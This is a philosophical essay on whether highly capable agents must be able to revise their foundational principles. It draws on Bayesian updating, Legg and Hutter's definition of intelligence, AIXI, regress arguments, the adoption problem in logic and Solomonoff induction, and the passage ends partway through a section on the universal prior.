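# Must highly capable agents be able to revise their foundational principles?

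## The question and the model of an agent behind it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in evidence and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Every agent has foundational principles, which are standards it uses to judge everything else and does not derive from anything more basic. One is its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. Another is its decision rule, the procedure it uses to choose an action given its probabilities and goals. Either could be mistaken, and it is an open question whether a highly capable agent must be able to find such a mistake in itself and replace the faulty principle.

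Wei Dai (2010) illustrated the question with an example in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The example is a machine that always takes the option with the highest probability-weighted value and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. It starts from a universal prior, which gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express and more weight to those that shorter programs describe. Such a machine could count as highly intelligent, but on Dai's account it could never realise that its prior was wrong, if it was, or that updating by Bayes' rule is sometimes wrong.

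Humans seem to manage both. Dai's evidence is the history of probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They then studied gambles and expected value, and went on to develop the idea of probability as a degree of belief, Bayes' rule as a standard for changing one's mind, the maximisation of expected utility, and the universal prior. More recently, some people who work with these ideas have come to think that the whole framework is wrong or incomplete. At several points people changed the standard by which they had been judging, which the machine in the example cannot do.

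The example assumes that the prior and the updating rule are at fault somewhere, and readers pressed Dai on this in the comments. One asked when updating is ever a mistake. Another answered with a thought experiment in which an agent does better overall by not acting on what it has learned, which belongs with the discussion of decision rules. A third doubted that anyone could call the machine wrong for repeatedly losing money on its bets, since perhaps making money is not its goal. A good reply was that an agent that loses because it expected something other than what happened has made an error of belief, whatever its goals are.

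That reply also shows why it helps to separate priors and decision rules from goals. Dai thought that if the universal prior is wrong, it is wrong for any mind, whereas in ethics objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find. This report is about priors and decision rules. It discusses goals for comparison, because most of the published argument about whether intelligent agents would question their own foundations is about goals.

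### How the model agent believes and chooses

The machine in Dai's example is an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose such an agent looks after a water pump that is either worn or sound. The agent can replace the pump or keep it running. Running a sound pump is the best outcome, running a worn one causes a flood, and replacing the pump is a tolerable expense either way.

The agent first needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such as 10 for a sound pump that keeps running, 6 for a replacement and 0 for a flood. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, decision theorists today mostly treat these numbers as measures of preference, and the preferences can be generous as well as selfish.

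The agent also needs a prior. It thinks 20% of pumps are worn, and that a pump has a 90% chance of rattling if it is worn and a 15% chance if it isn't. Multiplying these out gives the prior for this example, which is a probability for each of the four combinations of worn or not and rattling or not. The agent then hears a rattle.

| Possibility | Prior | After the rattle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worn, rattles | 0.18 | 0.60 |
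| Worn, quiet | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sound, rattles | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Sound, quiet | 0.68 | 0 |

The step from the middle column to the last is conditioning, which philosophers also call conditionalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out as a short procedure. The agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, here the two quiet ones. It then multiplies the remaining numbers by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again; 0.18 and 0.12 come to 0.30, so the agent divides each by 0.30. Finally it reads off its new confidence in any proposition by adding up the possibilities in which that proposition is true. Its probability that the pump is worn has gone from 0.20 to 0.60. Bayes' rule gives the same figure in one line:

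P(worn | rattle) = P(rattle | worn) × P(worn) / P(rattle) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.6

What remains is the decision rule. An expected-utility maximiser scores each act A by the sum, over all outcomes o, of the outcome's utility times its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

It then picks the act with the highest score. Before the rattle, running the pump scores 0.8 × 10 = 8, against 6 for replacing it, so the agent runs it. After the rattle, running it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent replaces it. The size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. If replacing it were worth 3, still between the best outcome and the worst, the agent would keep running the pump even after the rattle.

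The formula doesn't specify how to interpret "the probability of an outcome given an act". In causal decision theory, this probability depends on what the act would cause, while in evidential decision theory it depends on what one should expect on learning that one had done the act. These are different decision rules, but they agree about the pump because the agent's choice is no evidence of whether the pump is already worn.

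### What the observation left alone

In the pump case, the agent's confidence and action both changed, and an onlooker would say that it had learned something and changed its mind. But its utility function, its rule of picking the highest score, and its practice of conditioning all stayed the same. Its prior also stayed the same, although this is easier to miss because the probability it assigned to "worn" moved from 0.20 to 0.60.

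Before the rattle, the two surviving possibilities had probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12, a ratio of three to two. Afterwards they have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, which is the same ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology calls the preservation of such ratios the essence of conditioning. The rattle ruled out the other possibilities, but the prior had already determined how the agent would divide its confidence between the two that remained.

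An agent's decision can depend on the probabilities it starts with. A second agent has the same utilities and decision rule, hears the same rattle and makes no arithmetic errors, but it starts out thinking that one pump in twenty is worn. After conditioning, its probability for "worn" is 0.24. Running the pump scores 7.6, so the agent keeps it running.

If one pump in five is in fact worn, the second agent has started from a bad number. It can find this out if its prior also spreads some weight over hypotheses about how often pumps of this make wear out, because it can then inspect more pumps and condition on the results. In that case, though, the figure of one in twenty followed from more basic prior probabilities, which the agent used to correct the figure without correcting them. The word "prior" is ambiguous for this reason. Statisticians often use it for whatever probabilities someone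 holds just before the latest piece of evidence. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* distinguishes those from ur-priors, which on one common reading are the credences an agent should have with no evidence at all. Of these two kinds of prior, only the second, which the agent starts from, counts as a foundational principle.

Conditioning does not fix a starting point of that kind. Meacham's example uses a norm from the philosopher David Lewis that ties one's confidence in an event to what one believes about its objective chance. Someone who is sure that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but is 70 per cent confident of heads, violates that norm, and will typically still violate it after conditioning on new evidence. Meacham considers replacing ordinary conditioning with a rule under which an agent always goes back to its ur-priors and conditions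 them on everything it has learned since. That rule would correct a mistake made along the way, such as a miscalculation, but it would, if anything, make the agent more dependent on where it started.

None of this yet shows that a prior can be mistaken. The two core Bayesian norms are that probabilities should be coherent (none negative, all summing to 1) and that one should condition on evidence. These norms allow a very wide range of priors. After seeing a hundred ravens, all black, two agents with different coherent priors can sharply disagree, one becoming more confident that the next raven is black and the other less, without either breaking a norm. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit every coherent prior. Objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading one's confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. For a strict subjectivist, little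 may remain of Dai's puzzle as it applies to priors, since a coherent prior has no fault for the agent to overlook. The puzzle depends on some standard beyond coherence, and most people who have thought about the ravens want one.

The universal prior is one attempt to supply it. Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the idea in *Universal Intelligence* with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The obvious rule, twice the position in the sequence, gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but gives 58. A preference for simpler rules favors the first. The universal prior quantifies that preference by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it.

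The machine in Dai's example can estimate the probability that the next number is 58, or that a pump is worn. It can even estimate how well some other prior would have predicted its observations so far. But it makes all these estimates using the prior it has, and acts on them using the decision rule it has. The model has no step in which the machine evaluates its prior and decision rule without relying on them and finds them inadequate. This is a limit of the mathematical model, and a person, or a machine built differently, may not fit that model at all.

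### What counts as capable

The puzzle also includes the claim that such a machine could be highly intelligent. Whether it could depends on what intelligence is, and Legg and Hutter's definition suits the question best. They collected definitions from psychologists, including Alfred Binet and David Wechsler, who both devised well-known intelligence tests, and looked for common features. In these definitions, an individual interacts with an environment, has a goal there at which it can do well or badly, and must cope with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. Legg and Hutter combined these features and wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Capability means the same thing here. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes their definition among the main proposals.

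The breadth is essential. Legg and Hutter's example of an agent without it is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, and a change in the rules would have left it useless without human help.

Luck does not count as intelligence either. In another of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player wins the note by saying Yes and loses it by saying No. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying Yes every time, unaware that saying Yes this time will get him shot. A player who has missed the pattern might say No and live. Legg and Hutter still call Yes the intelligent answer, because they judge an agent by whether it takes the actions one would expect to succeed. Where it lacks experience, the agent has to rely on good prior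 assumptions. A good prior therefore contributes to capability, but the definition does not require the ability to criticise one's prior.

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, but their definition does not require any particular capacity or limit how an agent works internally. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to tests of this sort that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers could pass them without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care, because a table that succeeded across a huge range of environments would be as capable as anything else that did. They say that consciousness, creativity and emotion matter to the extent that they measurably affect performance, and they think creativity probably does.

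The same test applies to questioning one's own principles. If agents that can do this achieve more across many environments than agents that cannot, then highly capable agents will tend to have the ability. If they do not achieve more, an agent could reach any level of capability without ever doubting its prior. The definition is compatible with both possibilities, so it does not settle the question.

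AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score on the formal version of Legg and Hutter's measure. It starts from the universal prior, conditions on its history and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, which makes it very nearly the machine in Dai's example. But Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from a ranking built to reflect AIXI's own equations. The measure weights environments just as AIXI's prior does, so by this measure the prior cannot be mistaken and AIXI gains nothing by revising it. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody could build it. Its top score shows that the definition allows for a supremely capable agent with no capacity for self-criticism. It is much less clear whether an agent with limited resources, whose prior may fit its world badly, could do equally well without that capacity.

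### Dai's candidate explanations

Philosophical ability here means the ability to find faults in one's own foundational principles by reasoning, and to improve them. Dai used the word "philosophy" more loosely, and some commenters complained that the post never defined it, but its examples from probability and decision theory all fit this definition.

What puzzled Dai was that humans have the ability at all. Evolution is "lazy and shortsighted", as the post puts it, and could not have prepared for a distant need. It is hard to see what advantage in survival or reproduction a forager or an early farmer would have drawn from being able to criticise a theory of probability. Dai offered three possible explanations, without claiming to know how to tell which is right:

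- Philosophical ability is almost universal among possible minds, and expected-utility maximisers are a pathological exception.
- Evolution produced it as a side effect while selecting for something else.
- It is rare, evolution is unlikely to produce it, and humans have it by dumb luck.

These explanations lead to different expectations about agents other than humans. If the first is right, almost any capable agent would be able to examine its own principles, and the machine in the example would be mostly a theoretical case. If the second is right, an agent's ability to do this would depend on whether the process that produced it also favoured the trait that brought the ability along in humans. If humans have the ability by luck, agents that achieve a great deal without ever questioning their prior or their decision rule could be the norm, and humans the exception.

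## What it is to revise a principle, and whether something must stay fixed

Dai's explanations concern an ability that humans have and the machine in the example lacks. Several different abilities could fit that description, though, and the machine lacks only some of them. An agent might be able to:

- discuss a rival principle, as a historian can explain Aristotle's physics without believing it;
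- undergo a mechanical change, because something can alter the part of the agent that stores its prior or its decision rule;
- make a self-approved change, which it chooses because the change comes out best by its present principle;
- change for an outside reason, meaning one that carries no weight under its present principle.

The machine can discuss rival priors, and could probably write a fair account of why somebody might prefer one of them. Whether it can undergo a mechanical change depends on how its makers built it. The hard questions are about changes the machine itself approves and about outside reasons.

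Conditioning is not on the list, although the everyday phrase "changing one's mind" covers it. To check whether an agent has updated or revised, we can use Bayes' rule to work out what it should now believe, given its old prior and its evidence. If it does believe that, it has updated, however large the change. If it believes something else and has made no arithmetic error, then its prior or its way of changing its probabilities has changed. For a decision rule, the check is whether the old rule, applied to the agent's current probabilities and utilities, still gives the act the agent chooses.

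### Three hard cases

Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, while coffee itself does the heart no harm. A decision theorist defends causal decision theory in print and argues that giving up coffee would be pointless because it couldn't change anyone's genes. Yet she avoids coffee, as an agent using evidential decision theory would, because she would see her own drinking as a sign of heart disease.

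*Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) distinguishes the rule of logical inference that governs a person's reasoning from her theory of which rule governs it and her theory of which rule ought to. The same distinction applies to the decision theorist. Her decision rule is the evidential one, because that rule governs her conduct. She believes that causal decision theory is correct and ought to govern it, but she has not revised her decision rule. The case is harder if she also tells her friends to go on drinking coffee. Then one rule governs some of her choices and the other governs the rest, and it is no longer clear that she has a single foundation.

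Random damage is the reverse case, a change of principle without any reasoning. The agent that looks after the water pump stores 0.20 as its prior probability that a pump is worn, and a memory fault changes this to 0.05. It now keeps the pump running after a rattle, when before it would have replaced it. Devitt and Roberts set such cases aside as "boring". They say that surgery or a bump on the head could obviously change how someone reasons, but their question is about rational change.

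Still, a change for the better is little evidence that the agent recognized a mistake. If one pump in twenty really is worn, the fault has improved the damaged agent's prior, but the agent never noticed a mistake and is no better able to notice the next one. An owner with a thousand such machines could scrap the ones that did badly after each round of damage, and the survivors' priors would improve over time without any machine having reasoned about its prior. The agent's later opinion isn't good evidence either, because the old figure would be wrong when judged by the new one whichever way the fault had moved it.

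The last case is an agent that seems to have allowed for its own fallibility, because it has a prior over priors. The essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), in which someone has drawn nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the maker of the urn picked a chance of red at random between 0 and 1, and used it for every ball, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten red balls and ten white ones, and nobody puts the balls back, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red.

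Suppose an agent is unsure which of these two priors to use and gives each a weight of one half. Three reds in nine draws had a probability of 0.10 under the random-chance prior and about 0.15 under the twenty-ball prior. After the draws, the weights are therefore 0.40 and 0.60, and the agent's probability of red is 0.40 × 4/11 + 0.60 × 7/11, or about 0.53. The agent appears to have shifted some of its confidence from the random-chance prior to the twenty-ball prior.

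But the two priors and their weights add up to a single prior, P. Write P₁ and P₂ for the two priors, w₁ and w₂ for their weights, e for the nine draws and r for a red ball next:

P(e) = w₁P₁(e) + w₂P₂(e) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125

P(r | e) = [w₁P₁(e)P₁(r | e) + w₂P₂(e)P₂(r | e)] / P(e) = [0.05 × 4/11 + 0.075 × 7/11] / 0.125 ≈ 0.53

An agent that started with P, and had never heard of the other two, would reach exactly the same answer by ordinary conditioning. The prior over priors is therefore equivalent to a single prior. Adding further layers doesn't change this, since one can multiply the weights through to get a single set of numbers. The agent has not questioned its starting weights of one half each. If it had started with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would now put the probability of red at 0.40, and the draws provide no evidence about which starting weights were right. Spreading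 weight over several priors is often good practice because it lets an agent learn more, but the agent is still updating.

### What "must" could mean

Whether highly capable agents must be able to revise their principles depends on what "must" means. The word can express what is true by definition (a bachelor must be unmarried), what is required (a diver must have air), or what is likely given how something came about (someone who grew up in Lisbon must speak Portuguese).

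If the question is only about how to define intelligence, it is easy to answer and not very interesting. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require an agent to be able to revise its foundational principles, though a richer definition that included self-criticism would. The machine in Dai's example can achieve the same things whichever definition we choose.

If highly capable agents must be able to revise their foundational principles, then no possible agent could do very well across a wide range of environments without that ability. One counterexample would refute this claim. AIXI comes close to being one, but nobody could build it, so the version worth arguing about concerns agents with limited resources and a prior that may not suit their world.

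The remaining claim, about likelihood, is that the processes that produce highly capable agents tend to produce this ability too. A counterexample that is only possible in principle doesn't settle this, because nobody may ever build such an agent. Whether the ability is useful doesn't settle it either, because a trait can arise as a side effect. Blood is red because of the substance that carries oxygen in it, whether or not the colour helps the animal. Dai suggests that evolution produced philosophical ability as a side effect too, and the evidence for or against this has to come from how minds actually arise.

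All of this assumes that an agent can revise a foundational principle for a reason. There is an old style of argument that it can't.

### The regress argument

Take the agent with the urn again, and suppose that it doesn't average its two priors. It switches to whichever one has predicted better so far. After nine draws it puts the probability of red at 7/11, or 0.64, where conditioning would have given 0.53. By the check above, this is a revision. Yet the agent got there by following a rule, "use the best predictor so far", and it has not altered that rule. A sceptic can reply that the rule was its real foundation all along. The regress argument makes the same reply to every supposed revision:

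1. An agent that revises a principle for a reason judges the principle worse than some rival.
2. To judge one thing worse than another, it has to use a standard.
3. If the standard is something other than the principle, then the standard was the agent's real foundation, and the principle was not.
4. If the standard is the principle itself, then the agent has been applying its foundation throughout, and has made at most a self-approved change.
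5. The same holds for any standard that turns up at step 3. A finite agent can't have an endless series of standards, so the series stops at one that the agent doesn't judge by anything else.

It would follow that every agent has some standard that it cannot change for an outside reason.

The classic text against the series going on for ever is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a three-page dialogue about a step in Euclid. The Tortoise grants (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet grant (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why it should then accept Z. That takes another statement (D), that if A, B and C are true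 then Z must be true, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, with several million still to come.

Carroll doesn't state a moral, but one lesson is that a rule of inference has its effect when somebody follows it, and that writing it down as another premise only creates the need for another rule. An agent that had to consult a further standard before using any standard would never finish a judgement. So a working agent must always be using something that it isn't justifying at that moment.

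In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter argues that hardware is what stays fixed in real thinkers. *Lecture 6 Quotes*, a handout from a Rutgers University course, collects the relevant passages. Hofstadter writes that machines and people escape the Tortoise's regress in the same way, because both consist of hardware that obeys the laws of physics, and its lowest-level rules "run without permission". People do change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, in what he calls a tangled hierarchy. Beneath it lies an "inviolate substrate" of neurons, and nobody can change how their neurons work by thinking. He illustrates this with M. C. Escher's lithograph *Drawing Hands*, in which each of two hands draws the other. Escher drew both, and neither hand can reach him. Similarly, a computer program that rewrites itself leaves the interpreter that runs it unchanged.

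Hofstadter is surely right that something stays fixed, but a fixed substrate doesn't guarantee a fixed prior. The neurons of someone who believes in the universal prior obey the same laws as those of someone who has just given it up, and those laws don't make either view more correct. The prior would have to be part of the substrate to be fixed along with it, and whether it is depends on the agent. Devitt and Roberts contrast an old mechanical calculator, whose wheels embody a method of addition, with a modern computer, which holds its program in memory. Changing the calculator's method takes engineering, while changing the computer's takes a new program. They add that any rule one machine stores and applies could be embodied in another without being stored anywhere. So the fact that an agent has a part that nothing in it can reach doesn't tell us whether its prior is in that part.

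### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The last step of the regress argument has another fault. Every judgement rests on some standard that the agent isn't judging at the time, but it doesn't follow that there is one standard the agent never judges. Similarly, a ship can have a sailor awake at every hour of the night without any one sailor having to stay awake all night.

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, compared people who try to improve their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can never put the ship into dry dock and start again from the keel. An agent might, for example, judge its way of measuring simplicity by how well the resulting predictions succeed, and improve it accordingly. It might later use the improved measure to decide how much a short run of successes should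 count. After enough such steps, it could have replaced every standard it began with while always having some standard to rely on.

W. V. O. Quine extended this view to logic in his 1951 article "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". On his account, we test our beliefs against experience together, as a connected body, so when a prediction fails, there are always several beliefs we could give up in response. People give up laws of logic last, because so much else would have to change with them, but Quine held that even these are open to revision. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or not. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) summarizes his position as the view that people can revise logical theories in the same way as scientific theories and for similar reasons.

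Step 3 also looks weaker in this light. It treats whatever an agent uses to criticise a principle as more basic than that principle. But a surveyor can check a tape measure against a steel rule, and later check the rule against the tape. Neither instrument is derived from the other, and each can reveal errors in the other. An agent's standards could be related in the same way. Each would then be foundational, because the agent doesn't derive it from anything more basic, but the agent could still criticise it using the others.

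A defender of the regress can answer that the surveyor needs some way of deciding whether to correct the tape or the rule when they disagree, and that perhaps this method never changes. If the method is a further standard, however, nothing so far prevents the surveyor from correcting it on some other occasion with the help of the other standards. If there is no such standard, and the outcome just depends on how the surveyor's brain works, then the fixed thing is Hofstadter's substrate again. Fairbank and Hlobil report a related worry, which they call the background-logic problem, that perhaps nobody can work out which logic is correct without assuming one. That is a reason to expect the conclusion to depend on which logic is assumed at the start, but it doesn't show that the conclusion must favor that same logic.

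Yudkowsky's essay turns the image of the ship into practical advice. To explain why he trusts Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, he asks how well it has worked and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work, rather than treating it as beyond question. He uses his present brain to answer, since he has no other. If a principle fails this examination, he says, one should change it and then look again with the improved principle. He points out that people who lose a religious faith do it in this way. While they still believe, they notice that prayers go unanswered, and they take the resulting doubt seriously because of standards they already have.

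Yudkowsky admits that this reasoning is circular, and tries to show that the circularity is harmless. A sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "the mass of a helium atom is 20 grams" also supports itself, but nobody can tell a plausible story of how the sheet would have come to contain the truth, as one can for a brain that evolved to predict its surroundings. He has no exact test for telling good circular reasoning from bad, and relies on common sense.

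The more serious difficulty is that a bad enough starting point can survive the same examination. Yudkowsky himself describes possible minds that expect a thing to be *less* likely the more often it has happened, so they treat a long record of failure as a reason to expect success. Asked why they keep using a prior that never seems to work, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" They may criticize themselves without reservation and still end up more confident than before. Yudkowsky asks whether most randomly generated minds would be wrong once they had become self-consistent. He answers that humans were not generated at random, because natural selection would quickly have removed brains with priors like that.

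This argument gives humans a fairly good reason to trust themselves. But it infers present reliability from past performance, so it would not persuade the minds it is about. An agent that came into existence in some other way would need a different explanation of why its starting point was any good. An agent that uses its own principles to examine them can therefore correct itself if it starts near enough to the truth, but the method doesn't guarantee that it starts there.

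### Taking up a rule by accepting it

Some basic rules of logic might resist replacement even one at a time. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, raised this difficulty in 1974, according to *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (Boghossian and Wright, 2024). Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, developed it decades later as the adoption problem. The problem is whether someone who doesn't reason by a certain basic rule of logic can begin to do so because he comes to accept that the rule is correct.

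The standard example is universal instantiation, the step from "all ravens are black" to "this raven is black". Kripke imagined someone who "somehow just doesn't see" that the instances follow from the universal statement (quoted in Cohnitz and Nicolai 2021). He believes that all ravens are black, but when a friend shows him a closed box with a raven inside and asks what colour the raven is, he doesn't know. The friend then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. He believes this too, but he still can't say what colour the raven is. To apply what his friend told him, he would have to infer that *this* universal statement implies its instances. That inference is itself a universal instantiation, so he could make it only if he could already reason this way.

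The same trouble seems to affect modus ponens, the rule that takes one from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Fairbank and Hlobil analyse the problem as a clash between four claims:

- To adopt a rule rationally is to start reasoning by it in virtue of having accepted it.
- To do that, one has to use the accepted principle as a premise.
- With some principles, using them as a premise already takes the rule in question.
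- People can rationally adopt any logical rule.

These can't all be true, and the replies in the literature differ over which to give up.

Devitt and Roberts drop the demand that accepting a principle should be enough by itself to make someone infer in accordance with it. They argue that reasoning is a skill, and that people who learn a skill from instructions always need practice as well. A high-jumper learning the Fosbury flop starts with instructions to approach fast, plant the foot at about 20 degrees to the bar, and arch the back. She trains until the movements are automatic, and by then she may have forgotten the instructions. Similarly, a coach could tell Kripke's man which inferences to make and when, until he could make them unaided. Padró rules out training on the ground that accepting the principle has to be his only reason for making the inferences. Devitt and Roberts reply that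 nobody could learn any skill from instructions on those terms, including typing or chess.

Advocates of the adoption problem ask how training differs from a pill or a blow to the head that happens to have the same effect. I would have to be a sceptic to deny that the difference lies in why the effect occurs.

A trainee takes up the practice because he has concluded that the rule is a good one, and he would have stopped if he had concluded otherwise. A change caused by a blow to the head isn't chosen for such reasons. In the terms used above, training is a self-approved change carried out by mechanical means. An agent can correct itself this way, whether or not the final step is called rational.

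Other philosophers doubt that any rule is basic in the way the problem needs. Fairbank and Hlobil report that, for Cohnitz and Nicolai, anyone who speaks a language and can make simple inferences already has the skills to adopt any formal rule of logic. Boghossian and Wright think the problem depends on "natural but resistible assumptions", but they reach a similar verdict to Kripke's by a different argument. They hold that one can't explain what certain logical words mean without using those words, so some rules remain out of reach for anyone who lacks them. Kripke took the problem to show that logic is, in an important sense, not revisable. Fiore's *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show* (2022) disputes this inference. The problem is also narrower than Kripke's conclusion suggests because, as Fairbank and Hlobil note, it concerns only how people gain new rules by accepting them, not how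 they drop old ones.

An agent can apparently adopt a new prior or decision rule without already using it. Suppose an agent has never conditioned on evidence and comes to accept that it should. To apply the rule to the rattling pump, it has to recognise the rattle as evidence and do some simple arithmetic, neither of which is conditioning. To adopt a new prior, it has to write down new probabilities. An agent that moves from evidential to causal decision theory has to work out what its acts would cause, which it can do without ever having chosen by causal decision theory. It has to use its old rule to decide whether to switch, so the obstacle, if there is one, is that switching may not be the best choice by the old rule. If some principles can't be adopted, they are most likely basic logical skills, such as applying a general statement to a case, which any agent that reasons would already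 have.

### What the regress rules out

The regress argument does show that no agent can judge all its standards at once, because it would have none left to judge them by. Yudkowsky makes the same concession when he writes that there is no argument one could explain to a rock. A consideration that carried no weight under anything in the agent, including its prior, its decision rule and its habits of thought, could still change the agent, but only in the way that the memory fault changed the pump-keeper. If a reason has to be outside the agent in that complete sense, no agent, however capable, can revise its foundations for an outside reason, and it would be odd to hold this against the machine in Dai's example.

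An agent's reason to revise one principle can also come from another. The decision theorist who avoids coffee might come to find her abstinence silly by the standards she uses to advise her friends, and give it up even though evidential decision theory gave her no reason to. Humans probably revise their principles like this much of the time, since they have many loosely connected standards and no official ranking of them. People who came to doubt expected-utility maximisation with a universal prior, for example, could weigh it against intuitions about particular cases, mathematical results, and their sense of the theory's purpose.

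A defender of the regress could reinterpret this history by saying that humans may have a single fixed foundation, namely whatever makes some arguments convincing to them, and that every theory of probability they ever held was a superficial belief by comparison. Even if that is right, Dai's puzzle remains. The human foundation allowed people to reject the universal prior, and the machine's foundation does not seem to let it do the same. We would still need to know why they differ, and whether capable agents in general resemble the humans or the machine.

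The machine has no standard beyond its prior and decision rule by which to check them, so it can make a reasoned revision only by using them to evaluate the change. If it can rewrite itself, it will score a new prior or decision rule like any other option, and adopt it only if it scores highest by the current prior and rule. If it can't rewrite itself, it can only keep conditioning on evidence, and a great deal depends on which hypotheses its prior gave weight to at the start.

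## What a fixed prior can and cannot learn

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis one chance in a million, and the evidence then starts to favour it. Each observation is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so each one doubles the odds:

odds after n observations = starting odds × 2ⁿ

The odds start at 1 to 999,999, and each observation doubles them. The agent's probability for the hypothesis is 34% after 19 observations, 51% after 20, and 99.9% after 30. An agent that starts at exactly zero can make the same observations and apply the same rule, but its probability will stay at zero however much evidence it sees, because doubling zero gives zero.

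Such an agent usually has no sign that anything is wrong. It divides its confidence among the hypotheses it allows and comes to favour whichever fits the evidence least badly. Updating fails only if something happens that has probability zero under all of them, because conditioning on it would require dividing by zero. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, says, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, that a predictor in this position would "go into a coma".

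The designer of a prior can choose which hypotheses get probability zero, but cannot avoid zeros altogether. Take hypotheses that each specify an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. At most ten of them can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all the hypotheses with nonzero probability can be put in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list contains every such sequence, so some of the hypotheses must have probability zero.

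### A prior wide enough to leave alone

The universal prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, leaves out only what no computer could generate. The agent's observations arrive as a string of bits, and a hypothesis μ assigns a probability μ(x) to each finite string x. The universal prior ξ is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

The list μ₁, μ₂, … contains every computable hypothesis, each weight is above zero, and the weights add up to no more than 1. Halving the weight for every extra bit of program gives wᵢ = 2^(−Kᵢ), where Kᵢ is the length of the shortest program for μᵢ. That length depends on the programming language (formally, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs). The agent predicts the next bit by conditioning on the bits x it has already seen, so its probability for a 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

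The case for leaving this prior fixed rests on a short proof, which Sterkenburg sets out. Score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Calling a fair coin costs 1 bit, a prediction that was 99% confident and right costs 0.014 bits, and one that was 99% confident and wrong costs 6.6. Since the sum for ξ(x) includes the term wᵢμᵢ(x), it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

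total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of μᵢ + Kᵢ

for every hypothesis in the list and every string, however long. Suppose a critic proposes a better prior, and the shortest program for it has 1,000 bits. An agent that keeps the universal prior will never fall more than 1,000 bits behind the critic, even if both of them go on predicting for a billion years.

Every computable prior the agent might want to switch to is already in the mixture as a hypothesis. If one of them predicts better, conditioning moves weight towards it, and the agent gets nearly all the benefit of switching without having to conclude that its own prior was wrong. I know of no better argument that an agent could manage without revision.

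AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyses a version in which the agent takes an action at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The universal prior now mixes environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce probabilities for the observations and rewards. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Its value V in an environment is the total reward expected from following it there, with later rewards discounted so that the total also lies between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ.

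### The halting device

Dai objects that the universal prior excludes some hypotheses that could be true. Some computer programs stop and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell the two apart in every case. If somebody handed the agent a device that apparently could, the agent would give zero weight to the hypothesis that the device was a true halting oracle, because no computer could generate all of such an oracle's answers. According to Dai, the agent could therefore never come to believe that hypothesis, even if it were true. A commenter replied that the agent would quickly learn to trust the device's answers, and asked what more there was to believing.

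We can check this with the loss bound. Suppose the device reports, in order, whether each of the first million programs halts, and then stops. One hypothesis in the agent's mixture stores only two numbers, the number of programs (a million) and how many of them halt. It runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, then classifies the rest as never halting, so it gets every answer right. Each number takes about 20 bits, so the hypothesis's shortest program has about 40 bits, plus a fixed number for the instructions and a few to mark where the numbers end.

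The bound limits the agent's total loss over the million answers to at most that length, whereas an agent that guessed would lose a million bits. The agent loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true answer a probability of one half or less, so this can happen only forty-odd times, plus the constant. Doubling the number of questions raises the bound by about two bits.

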